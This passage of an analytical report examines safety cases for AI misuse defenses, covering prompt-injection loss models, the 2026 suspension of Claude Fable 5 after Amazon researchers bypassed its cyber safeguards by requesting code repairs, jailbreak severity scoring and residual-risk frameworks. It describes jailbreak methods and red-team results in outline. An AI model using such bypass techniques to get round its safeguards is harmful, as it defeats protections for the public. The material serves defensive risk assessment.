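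Expected damage can also obscure the risk of rare disasters. Murray and colleagues note that damage per attack probably has a "fat tail", meaning that a few extreme events make up much of the total, and that experts find it hard to account for such events when estimating the average. Decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a certain amount.

Developers usually respond to uncertainty by choosing cautious inputs, but the caution compounds when those inputs are multiplied. A developer who doubles each of five such inputs raises the estimated risk 32-fold. Clymer and colleagues worry that overly conservative evaluations would "cry wolf" and needlessly burden companies.

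The paper also acknowledges that its argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, because evasion costs need time to accumulate and the developer needs time to respond. A promise to act within a month does not protect against someone who needs only one answer and can finish in a day. The paper leaves such cases as an open problem. For these harms, a developer would need defenses that make even the first success very unlikely, or measures outside the AI system that reduce the damage, such as repairing the infrastructure attackers would target.

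### Expected loss from prompt injection

Prompt injections often do their damage quickly, so a model of how long attackers persist is less useful than a simple product:

expected annual loss = N · s · q · L

Here N is the number of sessions per year, s is the share of sessions in which the agent reads a planted instruction, q is the success rate in those sessions and L is the average loss per success. Suppose an agent runs 10 million sessions a year, 0.1% of them contain an attack, 2% of those attacks succeed and each success costs $500. The expected loss is

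10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 × $500 = $100,000

If the same attacks had succeeded 30% of the time without the defense, the loss would have been $1.5 million, and the developer might report that the defense saves $1.4 million a year.

An attacker who adapts changes both s and q. Suppose someone practices on the agent until they have a text that works 40% of the time, then puts it on popular websites, so that 1% of sessions encounter it. The expected loss is now $20 million, 200 times the original estimate, because s is 10 times higher and q is 20 times higher. The defense may still be worth having, because if the same attacker would have succeeded in every attacked session without it, the expected loss would have been $50 million.

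Raising s can be very cheap. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) examines false news items aimed at AI agents that trade shares. One item costs less than a cent to generate and can reach every agent on the same news feed, pushing each into about $16,000 of trades. The attacker's cost doesn't rise with the number of agents that read the item. The loss is less predictable, because the victim may gain or lose money depending on how the market moves after the forced trade.

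Attackers can also raise q by choosing where to attack. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) compared customer service agents in different industries and found that attempts to obtain undeserved benefits had a success rate 28 to 54 percentage points higher in airline support than in the other settings. A developer who averages over all settings will underestimate q once attackers concentrate on the weakest one.

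The loss per successful attack also varies, and it doesn't always rise and fall with the success rate. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that attacks on workplace tasks succeeded least often of any area (31.7%) but caused the second-highest loss per success, after payments. An attacker after money may prefer a well-defended target with more to steal, so the developer should calculate the loss for each area and add up the results.

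Some successful attacks are also hard for the victim to notice. *SecPO* (2026) describes a training method that cut the success rate of injections roughly tenfold and made the remaining attacks take more work. On one benchmark, 140 attacks still succeeded, and in 75 of them the agent also completed the user's task. Users who get what they asked for have little reason to check what else the agent did, so the harm from such an attack can keep growing until someone discovers the attack another way.

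## What a successful attack after release shows

Once millions of people can use a model, someone will probably find an attack that works. The developer then has to decide which claims in the safety case are now false, which have become less credible and which still stand.

### Which claims one success refutes

If a safety case claims that no attack works, one successful attack disproves it. If it claims that no attack gives serious uplift, a successful attack disproves it only if the attack lets someone do harm that they could not have done with other tools. If it claims that expected harm is below the threshold, one success can't disprove it outright, because expected harm is an average over many possible attackers.

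A success can still make a claim about expected harm less credible. How much less depends on how surprising the success would be if the claim were true. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(finding, if the claim is true) ÷ P(finding, if the claim is false)

Suppose reviewers are 95% confident that expected harm is below the threshold, or odds of 19 to 1. In the first week, an outsider gets the model to do something mildly forbidden. Under the safety case, this had a 90% chance of happening, and with weak defenses it would have been certain. The odds fall to about 17 to 1, and the reviewers are still 94% confident. Now suppose the outsider finds a universal jailbreak instead. Under the safety case, this had a 1% chance of happening so soon, compared with 50% if the defenses were weak. The odds fall to 0.38 to 1, and confidence drops to about 28%.

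This reasoning works only if the developer writes down before release what it expects attackers to find. Otherwise it can call any finding expected.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had made such a prediction, at least in words, when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains that the company expected some narrow jailbreaks to succeed and aimed to make universal ones very expensive to produce.

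That same week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past the defenses. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, to review the researchers' report. Willison (2026) quotes her description of the experiment, in which the researchers gave Fable 5 and two other Claude models open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but provided repairs when asked for them. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same kind of request to locate flaws.

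*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and then spoke to the Treasury secretary. On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that required government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. On June 26, the government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported technique, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

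### Four accounts of the same bypass

The government's side presented the order as a last resort. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026). An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic (Axios, 2026). A source at Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat.

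An Amazon spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. But sources told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of other developers' models.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's fullest account. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 identified a number of flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave other models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On June 12 the company had mentioned only the discovery of minor, already known flaws, so it conceded slightly more in the later account. The demonstration is probably less alarming than it sounds, because developers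 often test a repair by checking that an attack that used to work now fails.

Outside security experts mostly sided with Anthropic. About 100 signed an open letter arguing that Fable 5 had no unique ability to find or exploit flaws. Moussouris thought the behavior was not a bypass, because defenders need a model that can repair code and test the result. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some export restrictions on AI may be justified, told reporters that such decisions need clear rules and consistent standards. S&P Global (2026) reports that the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none.

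Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* makes the best argument for the government. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release without defenses, so if people can easily bypass them, the public version could be just as dangerous. The argument is sound, but it depends on whether the bypass unlocked the abilities that made the unprotected model dangerous, such as chaining several flaws into a complete attack. Officials said it had unlocked dangerous abilities, but the press accounts don't identify one that other models lacked. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome of its comparison and chose Moussouris as its reviewer, but it named the models it tested, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the work.

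On this evidence, the Amazon report refuted the claim that no attack works, which Anthropic had never made, but not the claim that no attack gives serious uplift. No current model has defenses that nobody can bypass, which is what officials wanted, according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan.

The report did expose a weakness, however. The defenses treated two requests differently because of their wording, although the answers revealed much the same information. Reviewers therefore have reason to ask what other rewordings would work, including for more dangerous tasks.

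### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic places requests on a spectrum from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Its classifiers block harmful requests, ambiguous ones that could be used for either attack or defense, and some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A minor jailbreak gets an answer to something inside the safety margin, or sometimes to an ambiguous request. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behavior, so it is less serious than a universal jailbreak. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor.

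The margin works well against an attacker who can make a request look only slightly more innocent than it is, because the classifier will still block it. It offers less protection against a good disguise. If a harmful request looks like ordinary schoolwork, the classifier will rate it as clearly harmless, and widening the margin a little will not catch it.

One finding is hard to place in the minor category. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes June 9 posts by Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, about the team's progress toward a universal jailbreak. Within a few hours, the team had a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it sometimes worked for several steps of a harmful task in which the model used tools. SiliconANGLE took this for the jailbreak behind the export controls, but Anthropic's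 account suggests that was Amazon's. Help with several steps of a malicious task sounds more like a narrow harmful jailbreak than an intrusion into the safety margin, although the answers may have given attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

AISI's result also bears on a claim Anthropic did make, that universal jailbreaks would be very expensive to produce, because a few days of expert work had already produced a good part of one. In a safety case, AISI's result should probably have counted for more than the Amazon report, which got far more attention.

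### What the safety margin costs users

The margin leaves users with refused or downgraded answers. The open letter noted that Fable 5's cybersecurity protections were so aggressive that experts joked about them on launch day. Users lost more in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months.

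In August, the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. In the company's tests, this reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for much of their work.

Whether the margin is worth its drawbacks depends on how much harm it prevents. Anthropic found in its own tests that Fable 5 could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. But other models offered the same help with the code repairs in the Amazon report, so blocking those repairs prevented little harm.

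### A draft scale for severity

Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on.
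- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. For the rest, reviewers can raise the computed level, for example if no repair is likely soon or if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

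Adding the scores makes sense if each is roughly the logarithm of a quantity, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the quantities. Harm often behaves like a product. For example, a technique that is ten times as useful and reaches ten times as many attackers could do about a hundred times as much damage.

Capability gain depends on which other tools exist at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would score high, assuming no other tool could find it, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

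In a hypothetical case, a researcher spends two months on a technique that gets a model to find one type of flaw in hospital software as well as a top expert could, and better than any other tool. Capability gain is 4, the maximum. Breadth is low. Ease of weaponization is also low because the technique takes skilled prompting and many retries. The researcher tells only the developer, so discoverability is 0. A week later, someone publishes a program that runs the technique automatically. The scores for ease and discoverability jump, which raises the total, although nobody has changed the model or its defenses. Two years later, a free scanner finds the same flaws, so the jailbreak drops to CJS-0.

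The first-week rating is doubtful because, if one researcher found the technique, a hostile government might have found it too and kept quiet. The low scores for breadth, ease and discoverability would then keep the total low while a capable attacker was using the technique. Reviewers could raise the level, but they would be relying on judgment in the cases where a common scale would be most useful.

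A more general problem is that each developer measures capability gain against other developers' models. If they all release slightly more capable models every few months, each can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its own model adds little to the help attackers can already get, even though that help keeps growing.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon technique would score CJS-0, even though it was simple and, by mid-June, famous. That score is convenient for Anthropic, which drafted the scale after losing its flagship product for almost three weeks over the finding. The emphasis on uplift is still sensible, but someone other than the developer should do the scoring when so much depends on it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government set up a central process to receive jailbreak reports, assess their severity and respond accordingly.

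Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft CJS scale with three systems that security teams use for software flaws. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it, and SSVC helps a team decide what to do about it. The CJS scale rates severity and partly covers the likelihood of exploitation. A safety case would still need an estimate of how many people will use a jailbreak and how much harm each of them will do. The Frontier Model Forum's similar proposal doesn't provide that estimate either.

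### What "over 99%" supports

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. This is good evidence that someone who copies the technique will usually fail, but much weaker evidence that someone who changes it will.

Suppose the classifier blocks 99% of requests that use the published technique but only 60% of requests that seek the same result another way. An attacker who keeps using the published technique needs 100 tries on average to succeed, while one who switches needs 2.5. The 99% figure is correct, but it applies only to attackers who don't switch.

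Anthropic says that the classifier targets the behavior, not just specific wording. If so, many variations of the attack should also fail, but the announcement doesn't report how often they succeed. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new defenses and found both extraordinarily strong. A more useful test for a safety case would be to give a new red team the repaired system and a full description of the original technique, then ask it to get the same kind of help some other way.

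The repair also made Fable 5 flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had warned that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was wrong about the first point if blocking the reported technique counts as a fix, but right about the second. Anthropic's published list of intended uses counts repairing simple or already known flaws as benign, which is close to what the Amazon researchers had asked for.

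It is unclear how much harm the repair prevented. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws. Unless Opus refuses, the user may get much the same help. Lowering the success rate of an attack that gives no uplift leaves expected harm almost unchanged.

### Bounties, patches and further tests

Anthropic also opened a program for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to AI Frontiers, anyone can take part without a confidentiality agreement and may publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, but the company doesn't pay for reports. Anthropic's program for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is much more restricted.

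A developer may cite a lack of serious reports as evidence that the defense is holding. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely people who find a jailbreak are to report it. If nobody has found a universal jailbreak, the chance of receiving no report is 100%. If someone has found one and there is a 20% chance they would report it, the chance of receiving no report is still 80%, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that no one has found one. If there is a 90% chance they would report it, the chance of receiving no report falls to 10%, and the lack of reports is much stronger evidence. Paying for reports should make reporting more likely, since criminals may also pay for a working jailbreak.

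Patching speed is evidence about how long an attack stays useful. Anthropic had a new classifier less than three weeks after Amazon's report, within the one month that Clymer and colleagues assumed for a response in their simulation. But Fable 5 was offline for nearly all of that time, so the episode doesn't show how long customers would have used a vulnerable model if the government had not intervened. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic now promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. The promise covers only the start of the response, so a safety case would need measured times for each stage, from the first misuse to a working repair.

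The developer also has to find out whether anyone used the jailbreak before the repair. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks. In the Amazon case, Semafor reported that some in the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the technique. Nolan notes that the evidence was unclear and that, according to Anthropic, the White House never raised the suspicion with the company.

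Other public claims against Fable 5 were broader than Amazon's. Shortly after launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced that the model was "liberated" and published screenshots on subjects including cyberattacks, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that Pliny had bypassed the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers. Anthropic also said that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5, that the rest contained only general information that was already public, and that a wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had gotten past the safeguards to produce dangerous content. If this is right, Pliny refuted a claim about one layer of defense, the model's refusals. But Anthropic did the review itself, and could find only the misuse it knew how to recognize.

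Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, wrongly names Pliny's jailbreak as the cause of the suspension but reports useful test results. The bug bounty company 0DIN ran its catalog of known jailbreaks against each new Claude model and found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, where the suspension cut testing short. The trend is encouraging, but these were fixed attacks, and a count of jailbreaks doesn't show what they unlocked. Franco (2026) tested models harder, using four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests, with a panel of three AI judges checking each apparent success. Franco concluded that even the best models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated attack. This is strong evidence against the claim that no attack works, but an answer the panel judges harmful may still give an attacker little more than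 a search engine would.

None of this showed that a universal jailbreak exists in the areas that Anthropic's classifiers protect. As of June 30, Anthropic still knew of none for Fable 5, and FAR.AI also found none in its tests, published in July.

These results apply to the defenses as they were at the time. Sally Vincent, a threat researcher quoted in Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, cautioned that claims of resistance to jailbreaks describe a single moment. The usual worry is that attackers will improve, but the developer may also change the defense. When Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in August, it checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. But the people who attacked the model in June had faced a classifier that blocked almost everything in biology. Their failure to get past it is weak evidence about a classifier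 that lets far more through, so a safety case that cites their work would need new attacks on the new version.

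## Stating residual risk and judging it acceptable

Some risk remains however often a developer repairs its defenses. Safety engineers call this residual risk. A safety case has to state how large it is and how confident the developer is in that figure, and someone has to decide whether to accept the risk.

### How other industries handle it

Feakins and colleagues describe the usual order of work in safety engineering. Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard (a potential source of harm). If they can't, they try to make the harm less likely or less severe, and document each step. The "risk owner", the person or organization responsible for the risk, then decides whether to accept what remains or spend more on reducing it.

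Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explained in 2001 how it judges such decisions. A risk above an upper limit is unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances, and one below a lower limit is broadly acceptable. A risk between the two is tolerable only if its owner has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). For a member of the public, HSE's guideline upper limit is a one in 10,000 chance of death per year, and its lower limit is one in a million. HSE also proposed treating the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year.

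Under ALARP, the owner may turn down a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose stricter identity checks would cost a developer $2 million a year and prevent $1 million of expected harm. They would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the developer would probably have to adopt them, because a cost of twice the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. It could turn down a $100 million measure that prevented the same harm. No fixed ratio separates the two cases, so the owner has to defend the decision.

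Feakins and colleagues apply this process to a model that might help someone build a weapon. The developer can't remove all the dangerous knowledge from the training data, so it uses human feedback to train the model to refuse. That training is imperfect, so the developer also teaches the model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. Outsiders can see from the record what the developer did and why. But the example leaves out the hardest part, which is estimating how many harmful requests still succeed. The risk that the owner accepts at the end is that, as a side effect, the training makes the model more likely to flatter users.

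They also suggest that ALARP helps with possible catastrophes, where the harm is so large that even a negligible probability seems to make the risk infinite. It is hard to see how the rule could do this alone. If the harm counted as infinite, no cost would be grossly disproportionate for a measure that made it less likely. The owner needs a finite estimate of the harm and an upper limit on the risk that applies whatever the cost of meeting it.

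Feakins and colleagues point out that AI developers also lack the industry standards that engineers in other fields use to derive their safety requirements. The same company often sets the risk limit, estimates the risk and accepts it.

### Estimated risk and confidence in the estimate

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the risk that a safety case claims from the confidence that the claim deserves. It uses the analogy of a weather forecaster who predicts sun. If one in 20 of the forecaster's past predictions of sun was wrong, listeners can be 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% describes the forecaster's methods, not the weather. Similarly, a developer might claim that the yearly chance of a serious attack is below 1% and be 90% confident in that claim. A bolder claim, such as no risk at all, would deserve less confidence.

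The two numbers have to come together in the decision. In the earlier invented example, expected harm was 0.09 successful attacks a year with working defenses and 2.6 without any. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in the safety case and assume that the defenses are worthless if it is wrong. Expected harm is then

0.95 × 0.09 + 0.05 × 2.6 ≈ 0.22 attacks a year

More than half of this total comes from the 5% chance that the case is wrong. Halving the 0.09 with better defenses would lower the total by only a fifth, while evidence that raised confidence in the case from 95% to 99% would lower it by nearly half. When a safety case already claims a very low risk, checking the argument can reduce the estimated risk more than strengthening the defense.

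### Challenging a claim about attack resistance

To assess confidence, Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. They apply it to an argument that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities, but it also suits claims about defenses. Take this one:

*A novice who spends 100 hours trying has less than a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak.*

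The evidence is that 60 testers spent 100 hours each and none found one, which puts the 95% upper bound just under 5%.

Assurance 2.0 begins with the positive case, in which the developer has to write down the side-claims that connect the evidence to the conclusion. Here, the side-claims are that the testers are at least as capable as the novices in question, that the product has the same defenses as the test version, and that the graders can recognize a universal jailbreak.

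Reviewers then weigh the evidence by how much it changes their confidence. If they were already 90% confident because an earlier version had held up, a test that raises their confidence to 92% has added little. Another 60 testers of the same kind may not add much either. An automated attack that works differently could add more, because its failure would provide evidence that the first test did not.

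Next comes the negative case, a search for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues describe three types, each of which could threaten the claim about novices:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. For example, a university gives the same task to 50 students, and ten of them find a universal jailbreak.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. Activity logs might show that 20 of the 60 testers did almost no work. With 40 testers left, the upper bound rises to about 7%, and the evidence no longer supports the claim.
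- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but breaks its link to the claim. The testers worked alone, for instance, while real novices trade tips online.

The developer can address the problem with the logs by hiring 20 more testers. To address the problem of shared tips, it can run a new test in which people cooperate, or narrow the claim to novices who work alone and argue separately about the rest. Given the students' result, it has few options other than improving the defense or giving up the claim. Until the developer resolves a defeater, the challenged claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it.

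People who build a safety case want it to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend assigning others to argue against it. These challengers should include coworkers who had no part in building the case and outsiders with no stake in it. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defense system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch.

In the last stage, the developer lists the doubts that remain. They must be minor, and someone has to assess and accept the risk of each one. Barrett and colleagues found no method in Assurance 2.0 for assessing that risk, which is especially difficult for new kinds of attack. A developer may promise to watch for them after release, but it can't be sure of detecting an attack that nobody has yet imagined, or say how much harm it would do. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience in such cases.

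Reviewers using Assurance 2.0 can also combine the separate doubts into one number. Suppose they treat the test result as 95% certain and each of the three side-claims as 90% certain. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the whole claim is 0.95 × 0.9³, or about 69%. Without assuming independence, adding up the doubts gives a lower bound of 65%. A full safety case has many more than seven parts, and Barrett and colleagues calculated that even a seven-part fragment needs 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall.

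Few specialists trust such totals. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed numerical confidence negatively and one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little meaning to the absolute values and recommend using them for comparisons. Barrett and colleagues tried to make the inputs more reproducible by having 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts and estimate the probability of each defeater. The estimates varied little between runs, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right. The calculation is still useful for finding the doubt that most needs work.

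### What laws and company frameworks accept

A developer also needs a standard for judging the result. None of the main frameworks sets a maximum attack success rate or probability of catastrophe. The numbers they do give mostly define how large a harm must be to count. California's law on frontier AI covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

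The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk, explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. Their defenses must withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. Each company sets its own levels, and risk estimates may be numerical or qualitative.

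Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a "strong argument" instead of a number. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that every developer show that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The defenses should be hard to bypass "reliably" and "sustainably", so a jailbreak that works once, or for a day, would not necessarily violate the standard. For models that could replace rare weapons experts, even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Anthropic expects to meet the first standard but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. For its own products, it promises classifiers at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers, which is a clear minimum, although attackers have improved since those classifiers were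 introduced.

OpenAI's framework requires defenses that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For each defense, the company chooses how to measure its effectiveness and what level it must reach. The suggested measures are fairly well suited to testing defenses against adaptive attackers, since they include red-team success for a given amount of resources and the time needed to patch a new jailbreak. But the framework doesn't give the required levels. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

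The same framework set no standard for defenses at its highest level, "Critical", and required OpenAI to halt further development of a model at that level until the company had specified one. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, concluded that Astra had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards.

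Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires the residual risk of misuse to be at an "acceptable level". Reviewers consider how well the defenses work, how widely the company will release the model, what other public models can do and how often similar misuse has happened. The most dangerous models also need a safety case. Google acknowledges that these assessments will often be partly subjective.

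| Framework | Standard for defenses | Comparison it allows | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Acceptable risk, with a safety margin | A similar model that has already been assessed | The company, under EU supervision |
| Anthropic | Strong argument that users are not significantly more likely to cause catastrophe | Competitors' models, under extra conditions | Chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy |
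| OpenAI | Severe risk "sufficiently minimized" | Competitors' models, under extra conditions | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision |
| Google | Residual risk at an "acceptable level" | Other public models | The "appropriate governance function" |

All four depend on expert judgment, so the quality of the evidence and who judges it matter more. Anthropic and OpenAI at least make clear who makes the final decision, while an outsider can't tell from Google's wording who is responsible for the risk.

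AISI's 2025 principles for evaluating misuse defenses help with the evidence. The developer first states what the defenses must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions. It then describes the defenses, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, and plans how to reassess them after release. Finally, it argues that the evidence and the plan are enough. The principles set no pass mark, but a developer that follows them has to state its requirement before it sees the results, which makes it harder to call whatever results it gets sufficient.

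### Absolute risk or added risk

The frameworks also leave room for disagreement about what to measure the risk against. Suppose attackers would cause 0.50 serious incidents a year without any AI, 0.90 with the models already available and 0.95 after a new release. The release adds 0.05 incidents a year, while AI as a whole adds 0.45. If the limit is 0.10, the developer meets it when the limit applies only to what the release adds, but not when it applies to AI as a whole.

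The best argument for considering only the added risk is that withholding a model prevents no harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and it deprives other users of the benefits. Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument. If careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research on leading models. This reasoning led the company to change its policy. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels", whatever competitors did. The current policy presents the strictest standards as recommendations for the whole industry and does not commit Anthropic to following them if its competitors do not.

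Supporters of absolute limits can reply that small additions accumulate. If ten developers in turn each raise the existing risk by 10%, the total grows to 2.6 times its original level. The harm to an attack's victims is also the same whether or not a competitor's model could have helped with it. An absolute limit forces someone to notice when the total has become intolerable.

All three companies partly avoid this problem by using a fixed baseline when they define dangerous abilities. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, Google's is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's, for the most serious biological and chemical threats, is the best AI models of 2023. A model therefore can't stop counting as dangerous just because its competitors have caught up. But the companies still use a moving baseline when they decide how much protection is enough.

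OpenAI may relax its requirements in response to a less careful competitor only if this does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than that competitor. If Anthropic argues from the risk it adds while the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish a comparison with competitors and explain what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. Where that argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and an independent trust must approve the decision. Google lists other public models as one consideration among several and attaches no comparable conditions.

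GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. Added risk is relevant to a single developer because it can't control what others release. A government can apply the same rule to every developer, so it has much less reason to accept a high total risk.

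A developer who relies on added risk must also prove that the other model gives the same attackers equally useful help at a similar cost, and that it will stay available. The argument fails if the other model's developer repairs it a month later. A safety case should therefore also state the absolute risk, as Anthropic's policy requires of its risk reports.

### A model statement

The table shows what a complete statement of residual risk could look like for an invented assistant. The example uses a moderate harm so that accepting some of it is conceivable.

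| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Harm and attackers covered | Extortion attacks on small companies by novices with less than $30,000. The statement does not cover criminal groups, governments or stolen copies of the model. |
| Attack budget tested | 60 paid testers for 100 hours each, with a description of the defenses and access to other AI models |
| Successes found | 360 of 18,000 attempts (2%), compared with 40% without defenses; no universal jailbreak |
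| Uncertainty | The defenses add between 50 and 150 days to a project. A novice has less than a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in 100 hours (95% confidence). |
| Untested attacks | Testers sharing discoveries, searches longer than 100 hours, languages other than English |
| Dependence between layers | The filters for requests and answers use the same underlying model. The 2% comes from attacks on the whole system, not from multiplying separate rates. |
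| Expected harm | $0.6 million a year if the assumptions hold (range $0.03 million to $1.2 million), or $0.85 million allowing for a 5% chance that they don't. The company's limit is $1 million. |
| Response time | The company cuts off access within a week after a universal jailbreak becomes public. Its last drill took six days. |
| Expiry date | Six months after release, or sooner if the defenses change or a much stronger attacking model appears |
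| Conditions for withdrawal | A public universal jailbreak that the company can't block within a week, or two confirmed attacks in a year that used the assistant |
| Risk owner | A named executive, with the date of the decision and the cost of each further measure rejected |

The expected harm follows from the earlier example, in which 50 novices a year start a project and each needs 200 answers. Getting 200 answers takes about 500 attempts at a success rate of 40% per attempt, and about 10,000 at 2%. At 95 attempts a day, the extra 9,500 attempts take a novice 100 more days.

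Nobody knows how fast novices would work, so the calculation treats 50, 100 and 150 extra days as equally likely. These give 0.49, 0.09 and 0.02 successful attacks a year, an average of 0.20. The average is more than twice the middle figure because most of the expected attacks come from the case in which the defenses add only 50 days.

Universal jailbreaks need a separate allowance. The test can't rule out that nearly 5% of novices would find one, which would be two or three of the 50 each year. If they needed ten days and kept the method to themselves, they would add up to 0.09 successful attacks. One public jailbreak a year would add about 0.02 if the company cut off access within a week. This brings the total to 0.31 successful attacks a year. At an average loss of $2 million each, the expected loss is about $0.6 million a year, compared with about $5 million without defenses.

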